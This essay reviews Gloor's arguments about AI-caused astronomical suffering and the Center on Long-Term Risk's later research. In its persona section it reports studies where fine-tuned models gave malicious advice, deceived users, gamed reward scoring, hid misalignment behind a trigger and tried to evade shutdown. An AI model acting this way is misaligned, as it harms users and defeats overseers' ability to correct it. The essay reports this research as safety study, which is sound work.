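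Gloor asks readers to imagine a perfect copy of somebody's brain on a computer, connected to a robot body with a carefully made face. The robot behaves exactly as the person would, and it pleads that it is conscious. How sure could we be that it felt nothing? Behaviour alone is weak evidence of feeling, because a machine built to imitate a person would plead whether or not it felt anything. But a brain emulation also copies the brain's internal pattern of computation, so people who deny that it feels anything have to explain what it lacks.

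Gloor also argues that many theories of mind allow for digital suffering. Functionalists think a mental state is whatever plays the right role in a system, so chips could produce one as well as neurons do. Other philosophers think that explaining what a brain does would fully explain consciousness. Gloor thinks even those who consider consciousness irreducible, such as David Chalmers and Galen Strawson, could accept sentient computers under some conditions. For example, if the brain relies on a quantum mechanism to unify its experience, quantum computers might be sentient. He adds that evolution would have kept such a mechanism only if it was useful, so AIs might use it too. This last argument is very speculative.

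Gloor dismisses "carbon chauvinism", the belief that only carbon-based things can be conscious, as an extreme minority position. The strongest objections to digital consciousness don't depend on that belief. The philosopher John Searle pointed out that a simulated rainstorm leaves nobody wet, and argued that a simulated mind need not think or feel. According to the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how the physical parts of a system affect one another. On this theory, an ordinary computer would have almost no consciousness even while running a perfect simulation of a brain.

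Gloor offers a fallback argument in *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*. Even if only certain materials can produce consciousness, an AI might use those materials wherever they help it achieve its goals. This is possible, but the AI would have little reason to use them if ordinary computers could do the same work without feeling anything.

Whether AIs can suffer was still an open question in 2026. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that feelings grew out of biological drives, that large language models have no equivalent of these drives, and that AIs therefore cannot suffer. Even if this is right about language models, it doesn't show that the workers Gloor describes couldn't suffer. An AI could build workers that have to keep themselves running and avoid damage, and these might have something much closer to drives.

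*The Algorithmic Blind Spot* (2026) raises a separate objection, that AI ethics has shifted its attention from documented harms to people to speculative artificial beings. This is a fair complaint about a field that is supposed to guide regulators today. It is weaker against Gloor, who chose his topic because of how much suffering the distant future might contain.

Gloor says most philosophers of mind think digital sentience is possible, so he considers a probability of 5% or less hard to justify. His argument could hold even if the probability were that low. At 5%, the expected suffering of digital minds is a twentieth of what it would be if we were certain they could suffer, which is a small reduction if space could hold millions of times as many minds as Earth.

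### Whether a few scenarios hold most of the suffering

Gloor writes that sources of future suffering probably follow a power law, so that a few rare and terrible scenarios account for most of the total. He compares them to wars and epidemics, where the few worst events have caused most of the deaths.

In the simplest power law, the probability that an event is larger than *x* falls in proportion to *x*^(−α), where α is a fixed number. If α is above 1, the worst fraction *p* of events accounts for a share *p*^(1 − 1/α) of the total. The result depends heavily on α:

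- If α is 1.16, the worst 1% of events cause about 53% of the harm.
- If α is 3, the worst 1% cause about 5%.

Researchers can estimate α for wars because there have been many wars. Nobody has observed a cosmic catastrophe, so there is no data from which to estimate it for s-risks. Gloor's claim is therefore an analogy, and in 2018 he called the power law a "plausible (though tentative)" model. He used it there to make the more modest point that if a few extreme events cause most of the harm, we can infer little from several decades without a world war about how bad the future could be.

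Even if the power law holds, Vinding argues that a broad class of moderately bad outcomes could be a better target for altruists than the extremes, if those outcomes are likely enough and easier to influence. According to DiGiovanni, focusing on the worst cases makes sense if a small number of factors cause much of the expected suffering and people today can affect them. Similarly, if mental illness has hundreds of causes rather than one main cause, a doctor may do better to treat patients one condition at a time.

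### People could do all of this themselves

Vinding's central objection is that humans could cause all of these outcomes without a rogue AI. Humans who settled space would also increase computation by an astronomical factor. They could use sentient workers, create huge populations without making sure they were happy, simulate evolution and fight wars. For example, the United States and China might carry their rivalry beyond Earth. Vinding thinks human-led settlement is significantly more likely than a takeover by a rogue AI, and he asks why altruists should focus on the less likely cause of the same harms.

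Much historical evidence supports Gloor's view. 80,000 Hours' *Mitigating Extinction Risk Isn't The Only Reason to Work on AI* includes the argument that atrocities have been so common that it would be suspicious if they had ended thirty years ago, especially since past societies often failed to recognize their own. *The case for suffering focused AI governance* lists possible human causes of astronomical suffering, such as misuse of AI, harmful institutions and concentrated power.

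Gloor answers that AI would expand faster and more efficiently. Vinding sees no reason why a superintelligence should build much faster spaceships than humans with advanced tools would. He adds that those who spread furthest would tend to be those who most wanted to expand. He expects human and AI settlement to converge on the best method of expansion within a short time by cosmic standards.

Vinding's argument is stronger, and Gloor's later work supports it. In 2018 Gloor argued that delays to space settlement hardly matter in the long run unless they last for millions of years. He quoted Bostrom's calculation that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years. If so, it makes little difference whether AI gets a head start of a few centuries.

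AI could still make settlement worse by letting its workers suffer far more than an advanced human society would. Sotala and Gloor point out that humans have some empathy and some interest in helping one another, and an AI might have neither. But empathy has not stopped people from keeping slaves or running factory farms, so this is only a moderate reason to expect human-led settlement to go better.

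The objection is weaker against the claim that AI matters, because humans who settle space would almost certainly use very capable AI, and Gloor's report already covers AI that does exactly what bad or careless people want. Vinding's argument is a reason to pay attention to the values of the people who end up in charge, rather than concentrating on rogue AI.

### Whether aligning AI reduces suffering

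Aligning AI with its makers' intentions can help prevent suffering. In *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, Gloor argues that an AI with compassionate goals would accept some loss of efficiency to avoid cruelty. It might run fewer or less detailed simulations, and build slightly slower workers that are happy most of the time.

Alignment that almost succeeds could cause suffering on a cosmic scale. An AI told to create as many happy minds as possible, but with a mistaken idea of happiness, might fill space with miserable ones. An AI with a random goal, by contrast, would have no reason to create so many minds for their own sake. An AI's makers might also fix a definition of suffering too early and leave out simple, insect-like digital minds that they would have come to care about.

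A very small error could be enough to cause suffering on this scale. Sotala and Gloor describe Yudkowsky's worry that if an AI contained a complete account of what humans value, a mistake that turned a plus sign into a minus sign would make it seek whatever humans most want to avoid. DiGiovanni recounts a harmless version of this mistake at OpenAI, where researchers meant to train a language model to avoid text that people rated badly, but a bug made the model produce as much of that text as it could.

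An AI with human values would also be vulnerable to threats. Because it cares about suffering, a rival might threaten to torture simulated people unless the AI gave up its resources. This blackmail wouldn't work on an AI that didn't care about suffering.

Alignment work could backfire if near misses involved enough suffering. Suppose the work takes ten percentage points of probability away from indifferent AI, and that nine go to complete success, with no suffering, and one to near misses. If *U* is the suffering under an indifferent AI and *N* is the average suffering in a near miss, the work removes 0.1 × *U* of expected suffering and adds 0.01 × *N*. It therefore does more harm than good if *N* is more than ten times *U*. Gloor thinks most near misses would involve about as much suffering as an indifferent AI would cause, but that the worst could involve far more. A few extreme cases could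 therefore push the average above the threshold.

This is why he calls alignment only "probably positive" for people who mainly want to prevent suffering, and stresses how much the results could vary. He expects alignment work to be roughly neutral or slightly positive if researchers pay little attention to the worst failures, and strongly positive if they take great care to avoid them. The probabilities are guesses, but the conclusion that the type of alignment work matters doesn't depend on their exact values.

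Gloor did not expect most futures to be near either extreme. He put the odds against a near-ideal future at 40 to 1, a chance of roughly 2.4%, assuming that civilization settles space and the only alternative is a much less happy future. Privately, he thought a near-ideal future was about a hundred times less likely, but he softened his estimate because others were more optimistic. He said he might raise the chance to as much as 10% if, for example, many countries banned factory farming within a few decades, especially for moral reasons. He also expected most bad futures to contain at least some "islands of happiness".

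Many of the futures in between could come from AI that works as intended. In *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance*, Leighton and Veldran (2026) warn about AI that escapes human control but shares the values of present-day societies. It might expand factory farming, spread wild animals to other planets or create more lives like those that now contain severe, chronic suffering. It might also lock in today's values so that people could never correct them. *Position* (2026), a related workshop paper, argues that human values are a poor guide for powerful AI because evolution shaped them for survival in small tribes.

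Gloor's 2016 report covers much of this category, which Leighton and Veldran present as overlooked. His "controlled" AI is one whose makers succeeded in giving it the goals they wanted, whether or not they can still switch it off. Leighton and Veldran add an emphasis on ordinary values. Gloor's examples include religious fanatics and psychopaths, whereas a society that continues to eat meat would be enough for the category they describe.

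Sotala and Gloor report a hopeful reply from Ben West, who thinks people are generally "not evil, just lazy". They farm animals because it is the cheapest way to get meat, and they would stop if growing meat from cells became cheaper. Factory farming could well end this way. But the same laziness would lead people to build digital workers that suffer if those were the cheapest to build.

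## From the essay's recommendations to the Center on Long-Term Risk's research

Gloor asks altruists to judge projects by their effect on AI futures, and he ends the essay with some tentative proposals. In the version that the Center on Long-Term Risk hosts, these include raising awareness of suffering-focused ethics, of the case against discriminating by species, and of the suffering of "weird" minds, such as digital minds that look and act nothing like animals.

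Gloor adds that human values may have no effect on an AI if its developers can't control its goals. He therefore thinks it could be especially useful to persuade the groups most likely to set those goals. This advice helps only if developers can control the AI's goals. He had covered the case where they can't five months earlier, in his June 2016 report.

### Fail-safe measures

In *Suffering-focused AI safety*, Gloor proposes "fail-safe" measures, which are meant to reduce suffering in the outcome if control of AI fails. He credits Tomasik with the central idea. The institute had previously focused on whether AI safety as a whole was good or bad for reducing suffering, but Gloor came to think it was more useful to ask which parts were good.

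He argues that avoiding a set of terrible futures may be easier than reaching one excellent future. Reaching utopia reliably requires at least four things: the right people must build the first dominant AI, know which values to give it, know how to give it those values, and protect it from many unexpected failures. If each step had a 50% chance of success given the earlier ones, the chance of all four succeeding would be about 6%. Avoiding astronomical suffering is less demanding. If an AI killed everyone and filled space with lifeless machinery, the resulting future would not be a utopia, but it would contain no suffering.

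This argument is good for any single bad outcome but weaker for all of them together. Gloor points out in *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems* that there are many separate routes to astronomical suffering, and that people tend to underestimate risks of this kind. Blocking one route leaves the others open, so fail-safe measures are most promising if a few routes account for most of the expected suffering, which nobody has established.

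Gloor suggests that safety researchers start with the problems that lead to the worst near misses, so that later progress is less likely to produce an AI with almost the right goals and terrible results. Researchers could, for example, write out an AI's values explicitly or have the AI work out what people would want after long reflection. Gloor would compare these two methods by how bad the outcome is when each fails, as well as by how often each succeeds. He also suggests working on whichever type of AI would have the worst failures, even if that type is hard to control, because a fail-safe needs only enough control to avoid the worst results.

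Two other proposals concern the AI's goals. An AI could have a simple, unambitious backup goal that takes over if its main goal fails certain safety checks, but it is difficult to choose checks that people with different values accept and that work when needed. Researchers who don't expect their AI to become dangerous could test it on a harmless "dummy" goal. This goal would have to be easy to program, be interesting enough to measure progress, and lead to a tolerable outcome if the AI unexpectedly became superintelligent.

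Backup and dummy goals suit an AI whose goal is written explicitly, so it is unclear how to apply them to language models. But Gloor's advice about which problems to solve first doesn't depend on how an AI gets its goals. In 2018 he recommended building AI that lets people correct it, and warned against trying to specify human values fully in early systems. He also thought that research on bargaining between AIs could be highly effective, and such bargaining later became one of the Center's main research subjects.

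### Other extinction risks and cooperation

Gloor was much less keen on preventing nuclear war and engineered pandemics. He estimated an 80–93% chance that such a catastrophe would only delay space settlement. He based this largely on conversations, especially with researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and said he had not thought about the question in much detail.

Preventing a catastrophe makes space settlement more likely, but it also prevents a future in which survivors rebuild with worse values or more hostile politics. Let *q* be the probability that survivors rebuild and eventually settle space, and let *r* be the suffering their civilization would cause divided by the suffering ours would cause. Prevention reduces expected suffering if *q* × *r* is greater than 1:

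- If *q* is 0.8, *r* must be above 1.25.
- If *q* is 0.93, *r* must be above about 1.08.

Prevention would therefore be worthwhile across Gloor's whole range if a rebuilt civilization caused 30% more suffering than ours. He thought a rebuilt civilization would probably be worse, but tentatively judged that it wouldn't be worse by enough to make prevention worthwhile. Nobody can estimate *r* to within 30%, so we don't know whether prevention increases or reduces suffering. This uncertainty is better support for his conclusion that the work is unpromising for downside-focused people than for his suggestion that it may be harmful.

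The effect is also small. If the chance of a catastrophe is 5%, preventing it raises the probability of space settlement by at most one percentage point. AI is an exception because an AI that killed everyone could then settle space, so preventing such an AI could prevent suffering as well as extinction.

Gloor opposes raising extinction risks regardless of this arithmetic, because he thinks morality includes respect for other people's goals as well as concern for suffering, and most people want humanity to continue. He also thinks population ethics is uncertain enough that people should give weight to views they don't hold. He therefore recommends projects that both camps can support, such as careful AI development and international cooperation, and regards some work to prevent extinction as part of a fair compromise.

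Some altruists say we should prevent extinction first and let wiser descendants decide whether to settle space. Gloor replies that this works only if careful and compassionate people end up in charge, and that such people would already have avoided most of the bad futures. He is more worried about futures in which they lose control. This is a good reply. He also grants that keeping the option open has some value, since our descendants will know more than we do.

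### Bargaining without the cost of conflict

After changing its name in 2020, the Center concentrated on conflict between powerful AIs. According to its *Research* page, its agenda from that year, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, still influences its priorities. The agenda most strongly influences its work on safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave every party at least as well off as the original way would have.

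In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want an oil-rich desert. Each appoints a representative to decide what to demand. If both send armies to claim the desert, they fight a devastating war. The countries could instead tell their representatives to leave the armies at home but to treat a clash of demands as if it were as bad as a war. The representatives would then face the same strategic problem and should make the same demands, but a clash would do no real damage.

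DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, give a numerical example in which two people's AI assistants must agree on one of three meeting times. Each cell below lists the first person's payoff, then the second person's.

| | Second assistant: slot 1 | Second assistant: slot 2 | Second assistant: slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First assistant: slot 1 | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
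| First assistant: slot 2 | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |
| First assistant: slot 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

If each assistant insists on its own user's favourite slot, there is no meeting and both people get 0. Now suppose each assistant also follows a rule to switch to slot 3 if their choices would clash and the other assistant has the same rule. Both people then get 1. If the assistants would have agreed without the rule, it changes nothing. Nobody does worse with the rule, whatever the assistants' original strategies were, and the assistants never have to settle whether slot 1 or slot 2 is fairer.

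DiGiovanni and his colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, each player will prefer a program that can renegotiate in some such way. The programs must be able to read each other's code, and each player must be certain that the others won't punish a willingness to renegotiate. Future AIs might satisfy these conditions better than people do, but nobody knows whether they will.

"Surrogate goals" apply the same idea to a rival that threatens a compassionate AI with the torture of simulated people. The AI could build a successor that also dislikes something harmless, such as the printing of a particular number, and that gives in to threats of printing it just as readily as to threats of torture. If printing the number would take the rival slightly fewer resources than torture, the rival has reason to make the harmless threat instead. If the successor refuses and the rival carries out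 its threat, it prints a number and nobody suffers.

A safe Pareto improvement could tempt agents to bargain harder, because failure would do less harm. Others might then refuse to take part. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni therefore studies how agents could show that they haven't raised their demands. He expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but worries that early decisions could prevent this. For example, developers might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then killed everyone, the AI could never get approval to adopt a surrogate goal.

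This research addresses threats and wars between agents that would rather avoid the damage. It offers little against a sadist, who wants the damage, and it doesn't stop an indifferent AI from building workers that suffer. Most of the evidence so far is mathematical. The Center has begun to test whether current models recommend commitments that would rule out safe Pareto improvements, and DiGiovanni has found that models mostly reason poorly about the subject.

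### Malicious personas in language models

The Center's experimental research also focused on conflict at first. Taylor's *Measurement Research Agenda* proposed identifying traits that make an AI more likely to take part in catastrophic conflict and testing current systems for them. The Center's *Model Persona Research Agenda* shifts the emphasis from measuring such traits to understanding and steering how they emerge. It also covers cruelty outside conflict, including spite, sadism and a desire to punish.

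A persona is a bundle of traits that tend to go together in the text a language model learns from. Training that strengthens one trait may bring out the others. The best-known evidence comes from *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025), on which Center researchers collaborated. The researchers trained models to write insecure code without telling the user, then asked them about unrelated subjects. The models' answers included claims that AI should enslave humans, malicious advice and deception. In a 2026 version published in *Nature*, the researchers report misaligned answers in up to 50% of cases and effects in several models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o.

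In one of their control experiments, the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, and the broader misalignment did not appear. This suggests the misaligned models had learned something about the kind of assistant that would secretly write bad code, and not just how to write it. In another experiment, the models became misaligned only when a prompt contained a certain trigger, so testers who didn't know the trigger would have missed the problem.

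These results matter for s-risks because Gloor expected uncontrolled AI to have goals unrelated to sentient beings. A language model learns from human writing, which includes much cruelty, so a failure in training could produce malice as well as indifference. But the experiments don't show that a model has a lasting desire to cause suffering, or that it would keep such a desire as it became more capable. The models behaved inconsistently and sometimes gave good answers. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that the misalignment varied across questions. They could partly predict the pattern from the models' internal activity before the narrow training, which might eventually help developers anticipate such failures.

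Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *School of Reward Hacks*, tested a more ordinary cause: reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored instead of doing the task properly. They trained four models on over a thousand examples of reward hacking on harmless tasks, such as writing poetry and simple computer functions. The models then cheated in new ways, such as choosing less knowledgeable graders. One, GPT-4.1, also wrote fantasies about dictatorship, encouraged users to poison their husbands and tried to evade shutdown.

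Since models sometimes learn reward hacking in real training, this is a plausible way for malicious traits to appear by accident. However, Taylor and her colleagues showed their models examples of hacking, whereas a model in real training would discover the hacks by trial and error. They call their evidence preliminary and want it confirmed with more realistic tasks and training. Like the work on insecure code, it shows bad behavior in small tests, and we can't infer from that how likely an s-risk is.

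The Center has also worked on a remedy. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained models on data that included an instruction to show the unwanted trait, then tested them without the instruction. In one experiment, every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. With the added instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model learned to use capitals but still answered in English during testing. Training probably changes the model's general habits less because the instruction already accounts for the Spanish. The method also reduced emergent misalignment.

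Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) later reported that prompts similar to the added instruction can still bring out the unwanted trait, and that inoculation prompting can weaken traits developers want to keep. They got better results when they left the instruction off examples known to be safe. The method is useful when developers know which trait to suppress and can describe it. Nobody has shown that it would work on a superintelligence, or on a form of cruelty that developers hadn't thought of.

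Warncke, Riché and Tan (2025) say in *A Case for Model Persona Research* that preventing malicious personas probably reduces both extinction risk and s-risk. This is plausible for suffering that an AI would cause on purpose. The most relevant experiment may be one that the Center had not yet published in late 2025, which tests whether training on zero-sum games makes models spiteful.

### The Center's resources and the essay's influence

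A very small group does this work. In its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025), the Center on Long-Term Risk sought $400,000 to meet its 2026 budget and described a year of turnover. Jesse Clifton stepped down as executive director in January. Tristan Cook became managing director and Mia Taylor research director, but Taylor left in August, and Niels Warncke took over the experimental research. The summer fellowship had record applications but accepted only four people so that each would get close supervision.

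The fellowship doubled to eight people in 2026, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026). Six worked on personas, one on safe Pareto improvements and one on broader strategy. The Center had narrowed its persona research to malevolent personas, and said a staff shortage was holding back its work on bargaining. It ran a four-week online course in August partly to find people to hire. The newest yearly entry on its *Transparency* page, updated in October 2026, was still for 2025.

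Gloor wrote for the institute that became the Center, which still hosts his essay, and the Effective Altruism Foundation linked to his 2018 post in its plans for 2019 and 2020. Caspar Oesterheld and Baumann both commented on drafts of the essay. Oesterheld later co-wrote the first paper on safe Pareto improvements, and DiGiovanni credits Baumann with an idea behind part of his own agenda. The fail-safe idea also remains in the persona agenda, under which an indifferent misaligned AI is better than a malicious one.

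None of this shows that the 2016 essay caused the later research. Tomasik had supplied the central idea for fail-safe measures, several colleagues were working on related problems, and DiGiovanni's long acknowledgements don't mention Gloor. The essay is better evidence of the group's existing beliefs than of why its direction changed.

### Knowing which way an intervention will push

Even a well-funded group could fail if nobody can predict how its work will affect the distant future. Some of the strongest arguments for this worry come from people at the Center. In *Bracketing Cluelessness*, Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025) argue that people who judge actions by all their consequences should often consider themselves clueless about which action is best. They explore setting aside the consequences we are clueless about. Someone deciding whether to pay for a stranger's malaria treatment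 could then count the benefit to the patient and ignore the unknowable effects on people a million years from now.

They conclude that this approach favors helping beings in the near term over trying to shape the distant future, which is almost the opposite of Gloor's advice. A defender of Gloor would have to show that we aren't clueless about a particular intervention. The size of the stakes can't settle this, because larger stakes increase the harm from a mistake as well as the benefit from a success.

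Interventions can also backfire. Researchers who learn how to suppress a cruel persona may also learn how to create one. The Center warns in its persona agenda that training a model to be aligned could instead teach it to hide its misalignment. Spreading concern for digital minds could make AIs easier to blackmail.

Vinding, who calls Gloor's work very important, favors broader efforts to improve values and institutions. He and Baumann later founded the Center for Reducing Suffering, which gives more attention to expanding moral concern and improving politics. This approach fits Vinding's argument in *What does a future dominated by AI imply?* that AI could come to dominate over many decades or even centuries, and that values could still become locked in. In that case, many people and institutions would shape the result, and there might be no single AI project to influence.

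Broader work has the same prediction problem, and its effects may fade before they reach the people who set an AI's goals. But better institutions and wider compassion would probably do some good even if the forecasts about AI were wrong. The disagreement with Gloor is smaller than the titles of the two essays suggest. The proposals he lists are about spreading values, so they are closer to the Center for Reducing Suffering's program than to the bargaining theory and model training that the Center on Long-Term Risk now pursues.

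To address the danger of backfire, the Center studies when an intervention is robust enough to try, a line of research it calls "strategic readiness". In an example from DiGiovanni's agenda, making an AI demand less allows others to exploit it, while making it demand more raises the risk of conflict. A safe Pareto improvement that leaves demands unchanged avoids both problems. DiGiovanni also limits his tests to clear mistakes in reasoning, because trying to change how models bargain in general could have harmful side effects.

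This is a sensible way to choose among interventions, but it doesn't remove the uncertainty. DiGiovanni's claim holds only if all else is equal, and he acknowledges that people or AIs might bargain differently once they expect a safe Pareto improvement to protect them. The Center has kept much of its research on robustness private, so outsiders can't yet judge how well it can use its methods to tell helpful interventions from harmful ones.
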